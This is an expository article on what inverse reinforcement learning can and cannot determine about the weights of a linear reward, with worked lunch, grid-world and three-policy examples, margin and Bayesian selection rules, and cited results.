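# What Remains Undetermined in the Feature Weights of a Linear Reward

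## Linear rewards and what they settle

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer supplies the reward function and a program searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists among the uses of IRL the study of animal behaviour, the imitation of a demonstrator, and engineering tasks for which a good reward is hard to write by hand. The problem is older than its name, and *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function from optimal control decisions.

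Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so behaviour alone does not determine the reward. A common assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which leaves only the weights to infer. This removes most of the ambiguity, but not all of it.

Suppose a student buys lunch every day at one of two places. The near one is 200 metres away and charges 9 euros, and the far one is 600 metres away and charges 6. An observer assumes that the student cares only about distance and price. The reward of a lunch is then w₁ times the hundreds of metres walked plus w₂ times the euros paid, with both weights presumably negative. If the student always goes to the far place, 6w₁ + 6w₂ must be at least 2w₁ + 9w₂, which simplifies to 4w₁ ≥ 3w₂. The weights (w₁, w₂) = (−1, −2) satisfy this, as do (−10, −20), (−1, −50) and (0, 0).

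### Policies and feature expectations

Lunch is a single choice. For choices with later consequences, the standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities T(s′|s,a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. The value of a policy is the discounted total reward that it earns on average:

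J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

A feature is a known numerical function of the state, or of the state and the action. With d features collected in a vector φ(s,a), a linear reward has the form r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), and the entries of w are the reward weights. The weights do not change from step to step, so they can move outside the sum and outside the expectation:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = w·μ(π)

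The feature expectations μ(π) are a vector of how much of each feature the policy π accumulates on average, after discounting. In the lunch example, they are (2, 9) for the near place and (6, 6) for the far one.

This splits the value into μ(π), which depends on the environment and the policy, and w, which depends on the agent's preferences. The split also exists without features, as Skalse and Abate point out, but the vector that describes the policy then needs an entry for every possible transition. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows the benefit of features for a learner that acts for a human and is corrected after each serious mistake. The paper's bound on the number of mistakes grows roughly with the square of the number of features and does not depend on the number of states.

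Under a linear reward, two policies with the same feature expectations μ have the same value for every choice of weights w, so a learner can imitate an expert by matching μ without learning w. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review covering both economics and machine learning, credits this observation to Abbeel and Ng (2004).

### Two kinds of expert

How much an observer can learn about w depends on what the observer assumes about the demonstrator. An optimal expert always takes a best action, so its choices reveal little about how much better that action is than the others. They imply only that w·μ(π_E) ≥ w·μ(π) for the expert's policy π_E and every alternative π. Each inequality restricts w to one side of a plane through the origin, and the weights that satisfy all of them form a cone. Multiplying w by a positive number changes none of the inequalities,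 so they never determine its scale, and w = 0 always satisfies them. Without features, the reward is even less constrained. Cao and colleagues give the example of a reward that assigns any positive value to the action the expert took and zero to the rest. Skalse and Abate add that, except in an environment with one state and two actions, some pairs of rewards agree on every optimal action but rank the remaining policies differently.

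A soft-optimal expert maximizes reward plus λ times the entropy of the policy, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. Such an expert takes every action sometimes and better actions more often:

π(a|s) = exp[ (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ ]

Here Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) is the value of the state, entropy bonus included. Taking logarithms for two actions a and b gives an equation where the optimal expert gave only an inequality:

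λ log[ π(a|s) / π(b|s) ] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

If the student goes to the far place on 88 days out of 100 and λ is 1, the logarithm of the odds is about 2, so 4w₁ − 3w₂ ≈ 2. Weights of −1 and −2 still fit, but −10 and −20 no longer do, because a student with such strong preferences would almost never go to the near place. Weights of −4 and −6 also fit, since one equation doesn't determine two unknowns. A third lunch place with a different trade-off between distance and price would supply a second equation.

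A soft-optimal expert fixes the scale of the weights only relative to the expert's own randomness, λ. Doubling both the weights and λ leaves every probability unchanged. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, makes the same point about rescaled rewards and noise. An error in the assumed λ is fairly harmless because it rescales the inferred reward without changing the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove this, and they also prove that the soft-optimal model can tolerate no other kind of error and still guarantee the correct ranking. People are not exactly soft-optimal, so real data will not supply equations as clean as those above.

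### The count without features

Suppose the observer knows a soft-optimal policy exactly, along with the transition probabilities, γ and λ, but assumes nothing about features. Cao and colleagues work out precisely what remains open. Pick any function v that assigns a number to each state, and set

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Under this reward, π is soft-optimal and v is its value function. Adding the discounted future value γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) to r(s,a) gives Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Because the probabilities π(a|s) sum to one over the actions, the formula for V(s) then gives v(s), and the formula for the policy gives π. This holds for any v, so any value function is compatible with π, and each choice of v determines exactly one reward.

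The ambiguity is one free number per state. With n states and k actions, the reward has n × k entries. The policy determines only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one, so n remain free. In a grid of 25 squares with 4 moves, the reward has 100 entries and the policy determines 75 numbers, which leaves 25 free.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains the loss by noting that the policy depends on the quantities Q(s,a) only through their differences across actions, so raising all of them by the same amount in one state doesn't change behaviour. An agent may enter a square because the move itself is rewarded or because it leads to later rewards, and the policy depends only on the two combined. Two rewards built on v and on v + u differ by u(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) u(s′). Up to sign, this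 is potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in some function of state to the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, as well as to Cao and colleagues.

The figure of 25 holds for an agent with no deadline. With a deadline, the agent's behaviour changes as time runs out, and one fixed reward has to account for all of those changes. That leaves fewer directions free, and sometimes the only change still allowed is adding a constant.

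### What the features remove

Replacing states by features significantly changes the problem when the reward must be linear in a few features. Cao and colleagues remark in passing that the replacement does not significantly change the problem, which is fair if the reward may be an arbitrary function of the features.

A reward in the grid is a point in a 100-dimensional space. The rewards that fit the soft-optimal policy form a flat set of dimension 25. The rewards that some choice of weights can express, called the linear reward span, form another flat set, of dimension at most d. Only rewards in both sets remain candidates. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, prove this intersection principle for soft-optimal experts with a deadline, and the reasoning carries over to the case without one. Here and in all the cases below, we assume that the true reward lies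 in the span. If it does not, the two sets may have no rewards in common, or only wrong ones. Under this assumption, any other reward in both sets differs from the true reward by a vector that is both a free direction and a weighted sum of the features.

How likely is such a vector? With two features it requires weights w₁ and w₂, not both zero, and a function u such that

w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) = u(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) u(s′)

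for every state and action. That makes 100 equations in 27 unknowns, namely two weights and 25 values of u. Setting everything to zero always works. If the features and the transition probabilities have no special relation to one another, nothing else does, and the behaviour determines the reward completely. By the same count, an overlap becomes unavoidable only with more than 75 independent features. This is the sense in which linearity removes most of the ambiguity. It does much less for an optimal expert, because there the fitting rewards usually fill a solid region of the 100-dimensional space, and a two-feature span typically cuts a whole wedge out of it.

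The counting argument is about typical features, but people don't pick features at random. They pick distances, times and costs, which are closely tied to where each move leads. Shehab and colleagues used a 5 by 5 grid with a wall along the left column and a deadline of 15 steps. The two features were the negative distances to a burger joint and to a charging station. Without features, the rewards on the squares along the wall were free to vary. With them, three placements of the landmarks left no ambiguity, while a fourth left an added constant undetermined. If the landmarks stand in opposite corners, for example, the two distances add up to eight on every square, so equal weights on both features give a constant reward.

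Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the principle in terms of the weights. For a soft-optimal expert with a deadline, a change ξ in the weights leaves behaviour unchanged if and only if the change in reward, ξ·φ, is potential-based shaping, apart from differences in situations that never occur. In other words, ξ·φ must give the agent no reason to prefer one action to another anywhere the agent goes. These unidentified directions form a linear subspace that does not depend on the true weights. Someone who knows the environment and the features can therefore compute which combinations of weights will remain undetermined before collecting any demonstrations.

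### Three kinds of leftover ambiguity

Sometimes different weights express the same reward function. If the observer of the student's lunches records the price in both euros and cents, one feature is an exact multiple of the other, and weight can move between them without changing the reward of any lunch. The intersection principle does not detect this because it compares rewards, not weights. More observations cannot determine the weights while the features stay collinear. This ambiguity does not affect predictions, but it limits how the weights can be interpreted, since a statement such as "the student puts no weight on cents" is meaningless.

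In other cases the rewards differ but lead to the same behaviour in every environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that, for optimal agents with rewards that depend only on the state, multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant never changes behaviour. Amin and colleagues add a known task reward to the unknown one, which fixes the scale, and prove that only the constant remains undetermined. They call this ambiguity "merely representational" and remove it by setting the reward of one reference state to zero. Skalse and Abate find a larger class of such changes, potential-based shaping together with positive scaling, because they let the reward depend on the next state too and hold the discount factor fixed. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that the constant is harmless only when the length of an episode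 is fixed or otherwise controlled. Subtracting one unit from the reward at every step gives a traveller who can end the trip early a reason to hurry.

The ambiguity that can do real harm is between rewards that lead to the same behaviour only in the environment where the demonstrations took place. When the features depend only on state and action, a shaping term has to average over the possible next states, and that average changes with the transition probabilities. A reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true one in the first environment can therefore lead to different behaviour in another. For unrestricted rewards, Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, the set of rewards that fit the training behaviour is as wide as their distance measure allows. Their proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state. They acknowledge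 that a restricted class of rewards can escape the result, and that restricting the class never adds ambiguity. For linear rewards, the danger is limited to the shaping that the features can express.

One way to reduce the ambiguity is to observe the same preferences in a second environment. Cao and colleagues show that two soft-optimal policies, from sufficiently different environments or under different discount factors, usually determine even an unrestricted reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a corresponding test for linear rewards. The unknowns are the two value functions and the weights, which gives 52 unknowns and 200 linear equations for the 25-square grid with two features. The weights are determined if the coefficient matrix has rank 52. Collinear features lower the rank, as does any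 combination of features that is constant everywhere, so full rank rules out these ambiguities as well as those that a change of environment would expose.

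## A grid world: all the weights that fit a policy

An optimal expert's policy constrains the reward only through inequalities, which Ng and Russell (2000) derived in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They tested their method on a 5 by 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower left corner and heads for the upper right corner, which has the only reward, and stays there. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. The observer knows the whole policy and all the transition probabilities, and has to find the reward of each square.

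### One inequality for each rejected move

If the reward depends only on the square, 25 numbers describe it. Write them as a vector R. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy π, and P_a the matrix when it always takes action a. The values of the squares under π satisfy V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no single change of move leads to squares of higher average value, that is, if P_πV ≥ P_aV in every entry. The reward of the current square drops out, because the agent collects it whichever way it moves. Substituting for V gives

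(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

A reward makes π optimal if and only if it satisfies this condition. With three rejected moves per square, the observer has 75 inequalities for 25 unknowns.

Many rewards satisfy all 75 conditions, including a reward of zero everywhere. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this solution degenerate because it makes every other policy optimal too. Any other constant reward does the same.

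### How the linear program chose one reward

To get a single answer, Ng and Russell added a criterion. Write g(s,a) for the entry of the left-hand side above that belongs to square s and rejected move a. It measures how much worse that move is than the chosen one. Their linear program looks for the R that maximizes

Σₛ minₐ g(s,a) − κ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to all the inequalities and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max. The first sum favours rewards under which even the best rejected move is clearly worse than the chosen one. The second is a penalty on absolute values, with a coefficient κ that the observer picks. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, this kind of penalty encourages rewards that are non-zero in only a few states.

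Doubling R doubles both sums, so if some reward has a positive score, the program scales it up until an entry reaches R_max. The observer's choice of R_max therefore sets the scale of any nonzero reward the program recovers. If no reward has a positive score, as happens when κ is large enough, the best answer is R = 0. The penalty also fixes the free constant, because among shifted copies of the same reward the program selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

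In the original experiment, a larger penalty gave a simpler reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a re-implementation by the GitHub user Shaz-5, the recovered reward closely approximated the true one. This match is due in large part to the penalty, which favours rewards like the true one, which was non-zero on only one square. An agent that received a reward of −1 on every square except the goal would follow the same policy, so the program would wrongly return the same peak in the corner.

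A second weakness appears when the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities. The inequalities allow ties, and because the program adds up the gaps, a large gap in one state can offset a zero gap in another. A small error in the estimates can then turn a tie into a violation. Komanduru and Honorio tested how often the recovered reward made the policy optimal under the true probabilities, using 30 random problems with 5 states and 5 actions and 30 with 7 of each. Their method minimizes Σ|R(s)| while requiring every gap to be at least 1, which excludes the zero reward and fixes the scale. With enough samples it succeeded in almost every trial, while the older program succeeded far less often. The problems were tiny and had a discount factor of 0.1, so the agents gave little weight to future rewards. Maximum-margin planning is also based on a required gap.

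### The same inequalities for weights

With linear features, R = Φw, where each row of the matrix Φ holds the features of one state. Let μ(s,a) be the feature expectations of an agent that takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. The condition for π to be optimal becomes

w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0

for every state s, chosen action a and rejected action b. There are as many inequalities as before, but only d unknowns. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the set of weights that satisfy them all the behavioural equivalence class of the policy.

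The set of weights that fit the policy is a cone with its tip at zero, like the set given by comparing whole policies. More demonstrations from an optimal expert only add inequalities of the same form, so they cannot fix the scale of w or exclude w = 0.

Brown and Niekum work out the cone for a grid of two rows and three columns. The journey ends in the top left square. The middle square of the top row is grey and the other five are white, and the two features record the colour. From the top right corner the agent could walk straight through the grey square, but it goes down and around. The detour passes through five white squares and the direct route through a grey one between two white ones, so the detour is at least as good if

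w_white(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ w_white + γw_grey + γ²w_white

With γ = 0.9 this simplifies to w_grey ≤ 2.539 w_white. The only other inequality that matters is w_white ≤ 0, since the agent would do better to stay on the board if w_white were positive. If w_white is −1, w_grey must be −2.539 or lower, but the policy doesn't determine how much lower. The two inequalities leave a wedge of about 21 degrees out of the 360 degrees of possible directions for (w_white, w_grey).

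### Three policies and a corner

It helps to compare whole policies instead of single moves. Suppose an environment has three deterministic policies, A, B and C, with feature expectations (3,0), (2,2) and (0,3), and the demonstrator follows B. For B to be at least as good as A, 2w₁ + 2w₂ must be at least 3w₁, so w₂ ≥ w₁/2. For B to be at least as good as C, 2w₁ + 2w₂ must be at least 3w₂, so w₂ ≤ 2w₁. Either both weights are zero, or both are positive and the ratio w₂/w₁ is between 1/2 and 2. In the plane of weights, this is a wedge from 26.6 to 63.4 degrees above the w₁ axis, about 37 degrees wide.

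In a plot of feature expectations, A, B and C are the corners of a triangle, and any policy that mixes them at random lies in that triangle. In general, the feature expectations of all policies, including random ones, fill a convex polytope if there are finitely many states and actions. The value w·μ measures how far a point μ lies in the direction of w, so the best policy for w is a corner that lies farthest in that direction. The weights that fit B are the directions in which no point of the triangle lies farther than B. This set is called the normal cone at B. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe the rewards that fit an expert in the same way without features, using a polytope of how often each policy visits each state and action. Comparing whole policies gives the same cone as comparing single moves if the agent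 starts in, or reaches, every state.

The width of each cone is 180 degrees minus the triangle's angle at that corner. The angle at B is 143 degrees, so its cone is about 37 degrees wide. The angles at A and C are only 18 degrees, so their cones are each about 162 degrees wide. Together, the three cones cover the full 360 degrees. Because B's cone is narrower, a demonstrator who picks the compromise B reveals much more about the weights than one who picks the extreme A. For example, weights of (0, −1) fit A, so a demonstrator who picks A may like the first feature or may only dislike the second.

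A rejected policy narrows the set of possible weights only if it comes close to being chosen. If the environment also had a policy with feature expectations (1,1), the demonstrator's choice of B over it would imply w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0, which was already known. Rejecting a policy at (1.5, 2.4) would imply 0.5w₁ ≥ 0.4w₂, which lowers the upper limit on w₂/w₁ from 2 to 1.25 and narrows the wedge to about 25 degrees.

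Any weights in the original wedge predict B correctly, except those on the edges, where B ties with another policy. In a new environment, the choice of weights can matter. Suppose the only options there have feature expectations (4,0) and (0,3). Weights of (1,1) and (2,3) fit the demonstration equally well, but (1,1) favours the first option, by 4 to 3, and (2,3) favours the second, by 9 to 8. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* narrows the set by using demonstrations in a second environment, which give a second cone. The true weights must lie in both cones.

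### Which demonstrations cut the cone

A demonstration usually shows only part of a policy, so it may leave a wider cone of possible weights than the whole policy would. In the six-square grid, if the agent starts where the routes through white and grey squares are equally long, its choice shows only that w_grey ≤ w_white ≤ 0. This cone is 45 degrees wide and includes equal weights. A demonstration from the top right corner, where the agent takes extra steps to avoid the grey square, is enough to give the same 21-degree cone as the whole policy.

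Brown and Niekum use this to design an algorithm for a teacher who knows the true weights and wants to show as few examples as possible. The algorithm computes the optimal policy and all its inequalities. It then checks each inequality with a small linear program and discards it if the others imply it. The remaining inequalities give the faces of the cone. The algorithm lists which faces each possible demonstration would reveal, then repeatedly picks the demonstration that reveals the most new faces until all of them are covered.

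Brown and Niekum compared their method with an earlier one by Cakmak and Lopes (2012), which picks demonstrations that reduce the volume of the cone and estimates that volume by drawing random points. The test used 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, and each demonstration was a single move in a single state. A learner then inferred weights from the chosen demonstrations, and Brown and Niekum counted how often the resulting policy took a wrong action.

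| How the teacher chose | Examples | Wrong actions | Lost reward | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10 million random points | 8.45 | 18.6% | 0.555 | 10,291 |
| At random | 17.70 | 10.1% | 0.015 | 0 |
| Faces, redundant inequalities kept | 66.74 | 0.6% | 0.001 | 12.4 |
| Faces, redundant inequalities removed | 17.16 | 0.7% | 0.001 | 1.0 |

About 17 moves were enough to convey a policy for 81 squares. When the algorithm kept the redundant inequalities, it needed almost four times as many examples and gained practically nothing. With random examples, the learner took a wrong action in a tenth of the squares but lost little reward, presumably because most of the wrong moves were nearly as good as the right ones.

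The volume method failed because it stopped too early. If a demonstrator takes two different actions in the same state, both must be optimal, and the two inequalities combine into an equation. In the three-policy example, if a demonstrator alternates between A and B, then w₁ = 2w₂, and the wedge shrinks to a single ray. With eight features, one such equation leaves up to seven dimensions open, but the remaining set is flat and has zero volume, so by this measure no uncertainty remains. A small volume is therefore poor evidence that the weights are known.

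Even a perfect set of examples can only narrow the weights to the cone. Brown and Niekum also built a learner that learns more from the same examples by assuming that a teacher picked them. It favors weights for which these would have been good examples to show. On a simulated ball-sorting task, it needed fewer demonstrations than a standard learner. The gain depends on the assumption, which doesn't hold when a person is simply doing a task and not choosing moves to teach.

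### When only zero fits

The inequalities can also exclude too many weights. Suppose a demonstrator follows each of A, B and C on a third of the days. If all three are optimal, they must have the same value, so 3w₁ = 3w₂ = 2w₁ + 2w₂, which holds only when w₁ = w₂ = 0. The average feature expectations are (5/3, 5/3), which is inside the triangle, and no point inside a triangle is the farthest in any direction.

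Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, give a general condition for this collapse. At each stage of the task, they collect the features of the actions the expert takes and of those the expert rejects. They conclude that if no hyperplane separates the two groups at any stage, only the zero reward fits. However, pooling all the states is too strict. Suppose a one-step task has a single feature, and the expert prefers 1 to 0 in one state and 5 to 4 in another. No cut-off separates 1 and 5 from 0 and 4, but any positive weight explains both choices. The comparison has to be made within each state, by subtracting the feature expectations of each rejected action from those of the chosen one, as in the inequalities above. If no hyperplane through the origin has all these differences on one side, w = 0 is the only solution.

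Komanduru and Honorio list the same collapse as one of three possible cases for rewards without features. It cannot happen with such rewards, because a constant reward always satisfies the inequalities. It can happen only when the features cannot express a constant, so this failure results from the linear assumption.

When a solver returns w = 0, the explanation is that the expert makes mistakes or that the features leave out something the expert cares about, not that the expert is indifferent. The inequalities cannot distinguish the first two. One remedy is to allow for mistakes, as Kim and colleagues do by accepting every reward under which the demonstrator falls short of the optimum by at most ε. Rescaling the reward would rescale the shortfall, so they have to fix the scale first. In the three-policy example, let the weights be non-negative and sum to one. The demonstrator who rotates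 through A, B and C then falls short by at least 1/3 whatever the weights, so no weights fit when ε is below 1/3. When ε = 1/3, the weights that fit are exactly those with w₂/w₁ between 1/2 and 2, the same range as for a demonstrator who always follows B.

Several imperfect demonstrators can narrow the set together. Kim and colleagues tested this without features on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. Under the recovered reward, the truly optimal policy fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with twenty, while the shortfall stayed near 0.55 for a method based on soft-optimal experts. The inequalities alone were not enough, because a constant reward still satisfied all of them, so Kim and colleagues picked the reward that put the demonstrators furthest ahead of a poor baseline policy.

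## Route planning from overhead maps: the largest margin

A robot that drives across open country usually plans on a cost map, a grid that assigns a cost to crossing each cell, and takes the lowest-cost path. Engineers often set these costs by hand, adjusting how much grass or a nearby building should count until the robot drives sensibly. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, learned the costs from example paths instead. A cost is a negative reward, so this is IRL with a linear reward. As in the grid world, the difficulty is that a whole cone of weights makes the example path the best one. To choose within the cone, they prefer weights that give the example path a clearly lower cost than the alternatives.

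### Roads, trees and a helicopter sweep

The first test used a single satellite image. Ratliff and colleagues sorted its colours into five classes. The features were each cell's class and smoothed versions of the classes that captured what lay nearby. They trained the learner on one example path in one part of the map, then used the learned costs to plan a path in another part with A*, a standard algorithm for finding lowest-cost paths. The planned path followed roads when the example had kept to the road, and stayed in the trees when the example had stayed hidden among them.

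The second test used laser readings from a helicopter. The features were the mean and spread of elevation, reflectance, hue and saturation in each cell, plus the local shape of the ground and smoothed versions of all these features. On new terrain the planned path often matched the teacher's. When it differed, it still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass.

Two simpler methods did worse. A classifier that predicted the teacher's next move was right 70 to 85% of the time but produced poor paths, presumably because a path needs a long run of correct moves. In the other method, a trainer who had already seen the margin method's learned cost maps labelled regions as low, medium or high cost. The resulting maps looked right, but the paths were significantly worse.

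These results are all about paths. No one knew the true weights of a driver who wants to hide, and Ratliff and colleagues take no position on whether a real reward function lies behind the examples. Taking no position is reasonable when a robot only has to drive well. According to *Solving Real Problems on a Real System*, a page on Ratliff's work, a team led by David Silver and Bagnell later applied the method to large-scale outdoor navigation, using example paths from human teleoperators.

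### The quadratic program

Let μᵢ be the feature totals of the demonstrated path on map i, and μ(y) those of any other path y. The loss Lᵢ(y) measures how much y differs from the demonstration. The simplest version counts the cells that y visits and the teacher did not. Ratliff and colleagues had somewhat better results with a smoothed count that is more lenient towards near misses. With n maps, the program is

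minimize ½‖w‖² + (η/n) Σᵢ ζᵢ

subject to w·μᵢ + ζᵢ ≥ w·μ(y) + Lᵢ(y) for every path y on map i

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The demonstrated path must beat each rival by a margin at least as large as the rival's loss, so a path that strays far must look much worse than one that strays a little. The slack ζᵢ is the amount by which map i may miss this target, and η is the price of slack. The original program also adjusts for the lengths of the paths and allows squared slack, which the experiments used.

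Suppose first that no slack is necessary. The margin then excludes w = 0, because both rewards would be zero and the constraint 0 ≥ Lᵢ(y) fails for any path with a positive loss. The margin also sets the scale of w, since doubling w would make it longer than necessary and halving it would violate the tightest constraint. Exactly one w is the shortest that satisfies every constraint. Its length doesn't measure how strongly the teacher cares, because it depends on the units of the loss. Counting each stray cell as 10 instead of 1 makes w ten times as long.

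A map has far too many paths to list, but the loss adds up cell by cell. The planner can therefore find the strongest competing path if every cell off the demonstrated path gets a bonus equal to its loss. The algorithm compares that path's feature totals with the demonstration's, shifts w towards the features that the demonstration has more of, shrinks w slightly, and repeats. If the demonstrated path still has the highest total when the other paths include their bonuses, its reward exceeds theirs by at least the required margin without the bonuses.

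### Same behaviour, different weights

In the three-policy example, A, B and C have feature expectations (3,0), (2,2) and (0,3), and the demonstrator follows B. If B must beat both rivals by 1, the constraints are

−w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1 (against A)

2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1 (against C)

The shortest w that satisfies both constraints is (1, 1), where both hold with equality. Suppose C counts as a worse mistake than A, so that B must beat C by at least 2. The second constraint becomes 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 2, and the shortest w becomes (5/3, 4/3).

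Both solutions predict B from the same demonstration. Their weights differ only because the observer chose a different loss function for each. In a new environment that offers only (9,0) and (0,10), the second option scores higher under weights of (1,1), by 10 to 9, while the first scores higher under (5/3, 4/3), by 15 to 13.3.

The penalty on the length of w is a choice too. Ratliff and colleagues suggest that an observer with a prior estimate w₀ could penalize the distance from w₀ instead of from zero. With w₀ = (3, 4), for example, B already beats A by 5 and C by 2, so the program returns (3, 4) unchanged.

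### Does a large margin find the expert's weights?

A large margin protects the demonstrated choice against small errors in w. At (1,1), the direction of w can turn by up to 18 degrees either way before another policy scores higher than B. At (5/3, 4/3), a turn of 12 degrees towards the first feature is enough for A to score as high as B.

Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023) show in *Learning in Inverse Optimization* that if each required margin is proportional to the distance between the two sets of features, the solution points in the direction farthest from the boundary of the cone, called the incenter. Each face of the cone comes from an observed choice, so this direction is the most robust to small errors in the data. The circumcenter instead minimizes the largest possible angle to the true weights. The two coincide in a flat wedge like B's, but they can differ when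 there are more features, and the circumcenter is generally intractable to compute.

None of this makes the expert's own weights likely to lie in the middle of the cone. An expert with weights of (10, 19) follows B just as reliably as one with (1, 1). Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues simulated shoppers choosing among six products and found that the incenter came closer to the true weights than an arbitrary consistent vector or the circumcenter, and predicted new choices better. But they drew the true weights uniformly between 0 and 1, which helps make the middle of the cone a good guess. If most real shoppers were nearly indifferent to some product, their weights would cluster near an edge of the cone and the incenter would be systematically off.

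Weights close to the true ones do not guarantee good behaviour either. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested several methods on a 24 by 24 grid with 36 weights and ten short demonstrations. The margin method's weights were 0.85 away from the true ones, but its policy lost 10.74 in value. A maximum-entropy method, which treats better paths as more probable, was 6.05 away and lost 0.33. Choi and Kim attribute the margin method's poor policy to the small amount of data. Its weights were close because the true weights had been drawn from a normal distribution around zero, and penalizing ‖w‖² amounts to assuming such a distribution.

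### Averaging under a stated prior

Ramachandran and Amir state such assumptions openly in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that represents the observer's beliefs before seeing any behaviour. It can be uniform if the observer knows only the range of the rewards, or concentrated near zero if most states probably have negligible rewards. They then assume that the expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(αQ*(s,a)), where Q* is the value of taking a and behaving optimally afterwards, and α expresses confidence in the expert. Bayes' rule combines the prior with these action probabilities to give a posterior distribution over rewards.

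The recommended single estimate of the weights is the posterior mean, which minimizes the expected squared error. It is also the right reward to plan with, because the value w·μ(π) is linear in w. A policy's average value over the posterior therefore equals its value under the mean weights, so the best policy for the mean weights has the highest expected value.

If the demonstrator is certain to follow the best policy, the posterior is the prior restricted to the cone. In the three-policy example, a uniform prior with both weights between −1 and 1 gives a mean of (7/12, 7/12), the same direction as the solution with equal margins. If w₁ can range from −2 to 2, the mean is (5/6, 2/3). This is half of (5/3, 4/3), so doubling the range of w₁ has the same effect on the direction as doubling the required margin against C. The Bayesian answer depends just as much on a choice by the observer, but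 it has the advantage that this choice is a claim about the expert, which other people can dispute or test, whereas a loss function describes which mistakes the observer wants to avoid.

A uniform prior over rewards does not give all policies equal weight, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. In the example, the uniform prior on the square gives B a probability of 12.5% before any observation, and A and C almost 44% each. Lazzati and Metelli construct priors that make every deterministic policy equally likely, then average over the rewards that fit the observations.

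The posterior mean can even contradict the demonstration. When α is finite, weights outside the cone keep some probability and can pull the mean out, whereas an average of weights inside the cone would stay inside because the cone is convex. Choi and Kim show this for five states in a row, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right. The expert always heads right. Although the priors were centred on the true rewards, the posterior mean made it optimal to stay at the left end once there. Choi and Kim prefer the single most probable reward, which avoided the mistake.

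Many older selection rules are estimates of this kind with an unstated prior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's program for the grid world returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. Choi and Kim prove a similar result, with a normal prior, for the margin method without its loss function. If the demonstrated policy is known exactly, however, only the loss function keeps the optimum away from w = 0, because zero weights are the most probable under the prior and also make every policy optimal.

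An observer can also guard against the worst case instead of picking one reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that there is no clear reason to plan with an arbitrary reward from the consistent set. They choose the action whose largest possible loss over the set is smallest. Between (9,0) and (0,10), with weights that fit B and sum to one, the first option could fall short by up to 3.67 and the second by up to 2.67, so an observer using this rule would pick the second.

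### When no weights make the demonstration best

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that the margin method has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and much better than every alternative. They expect this to happen often, because people make mistakes when they demonstrate a task and the features leave out relevant information.

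With slack, the program always has a solution. Suppose the demonstrator follows B on nine days out of ten and A on the tenth, and each wrong policy has a loss of 1. No w makes both choices best by a margin. But if the slack penalty η is at least 2.5, the program assigns a large slack to the tenth day and still returns (1, 1).

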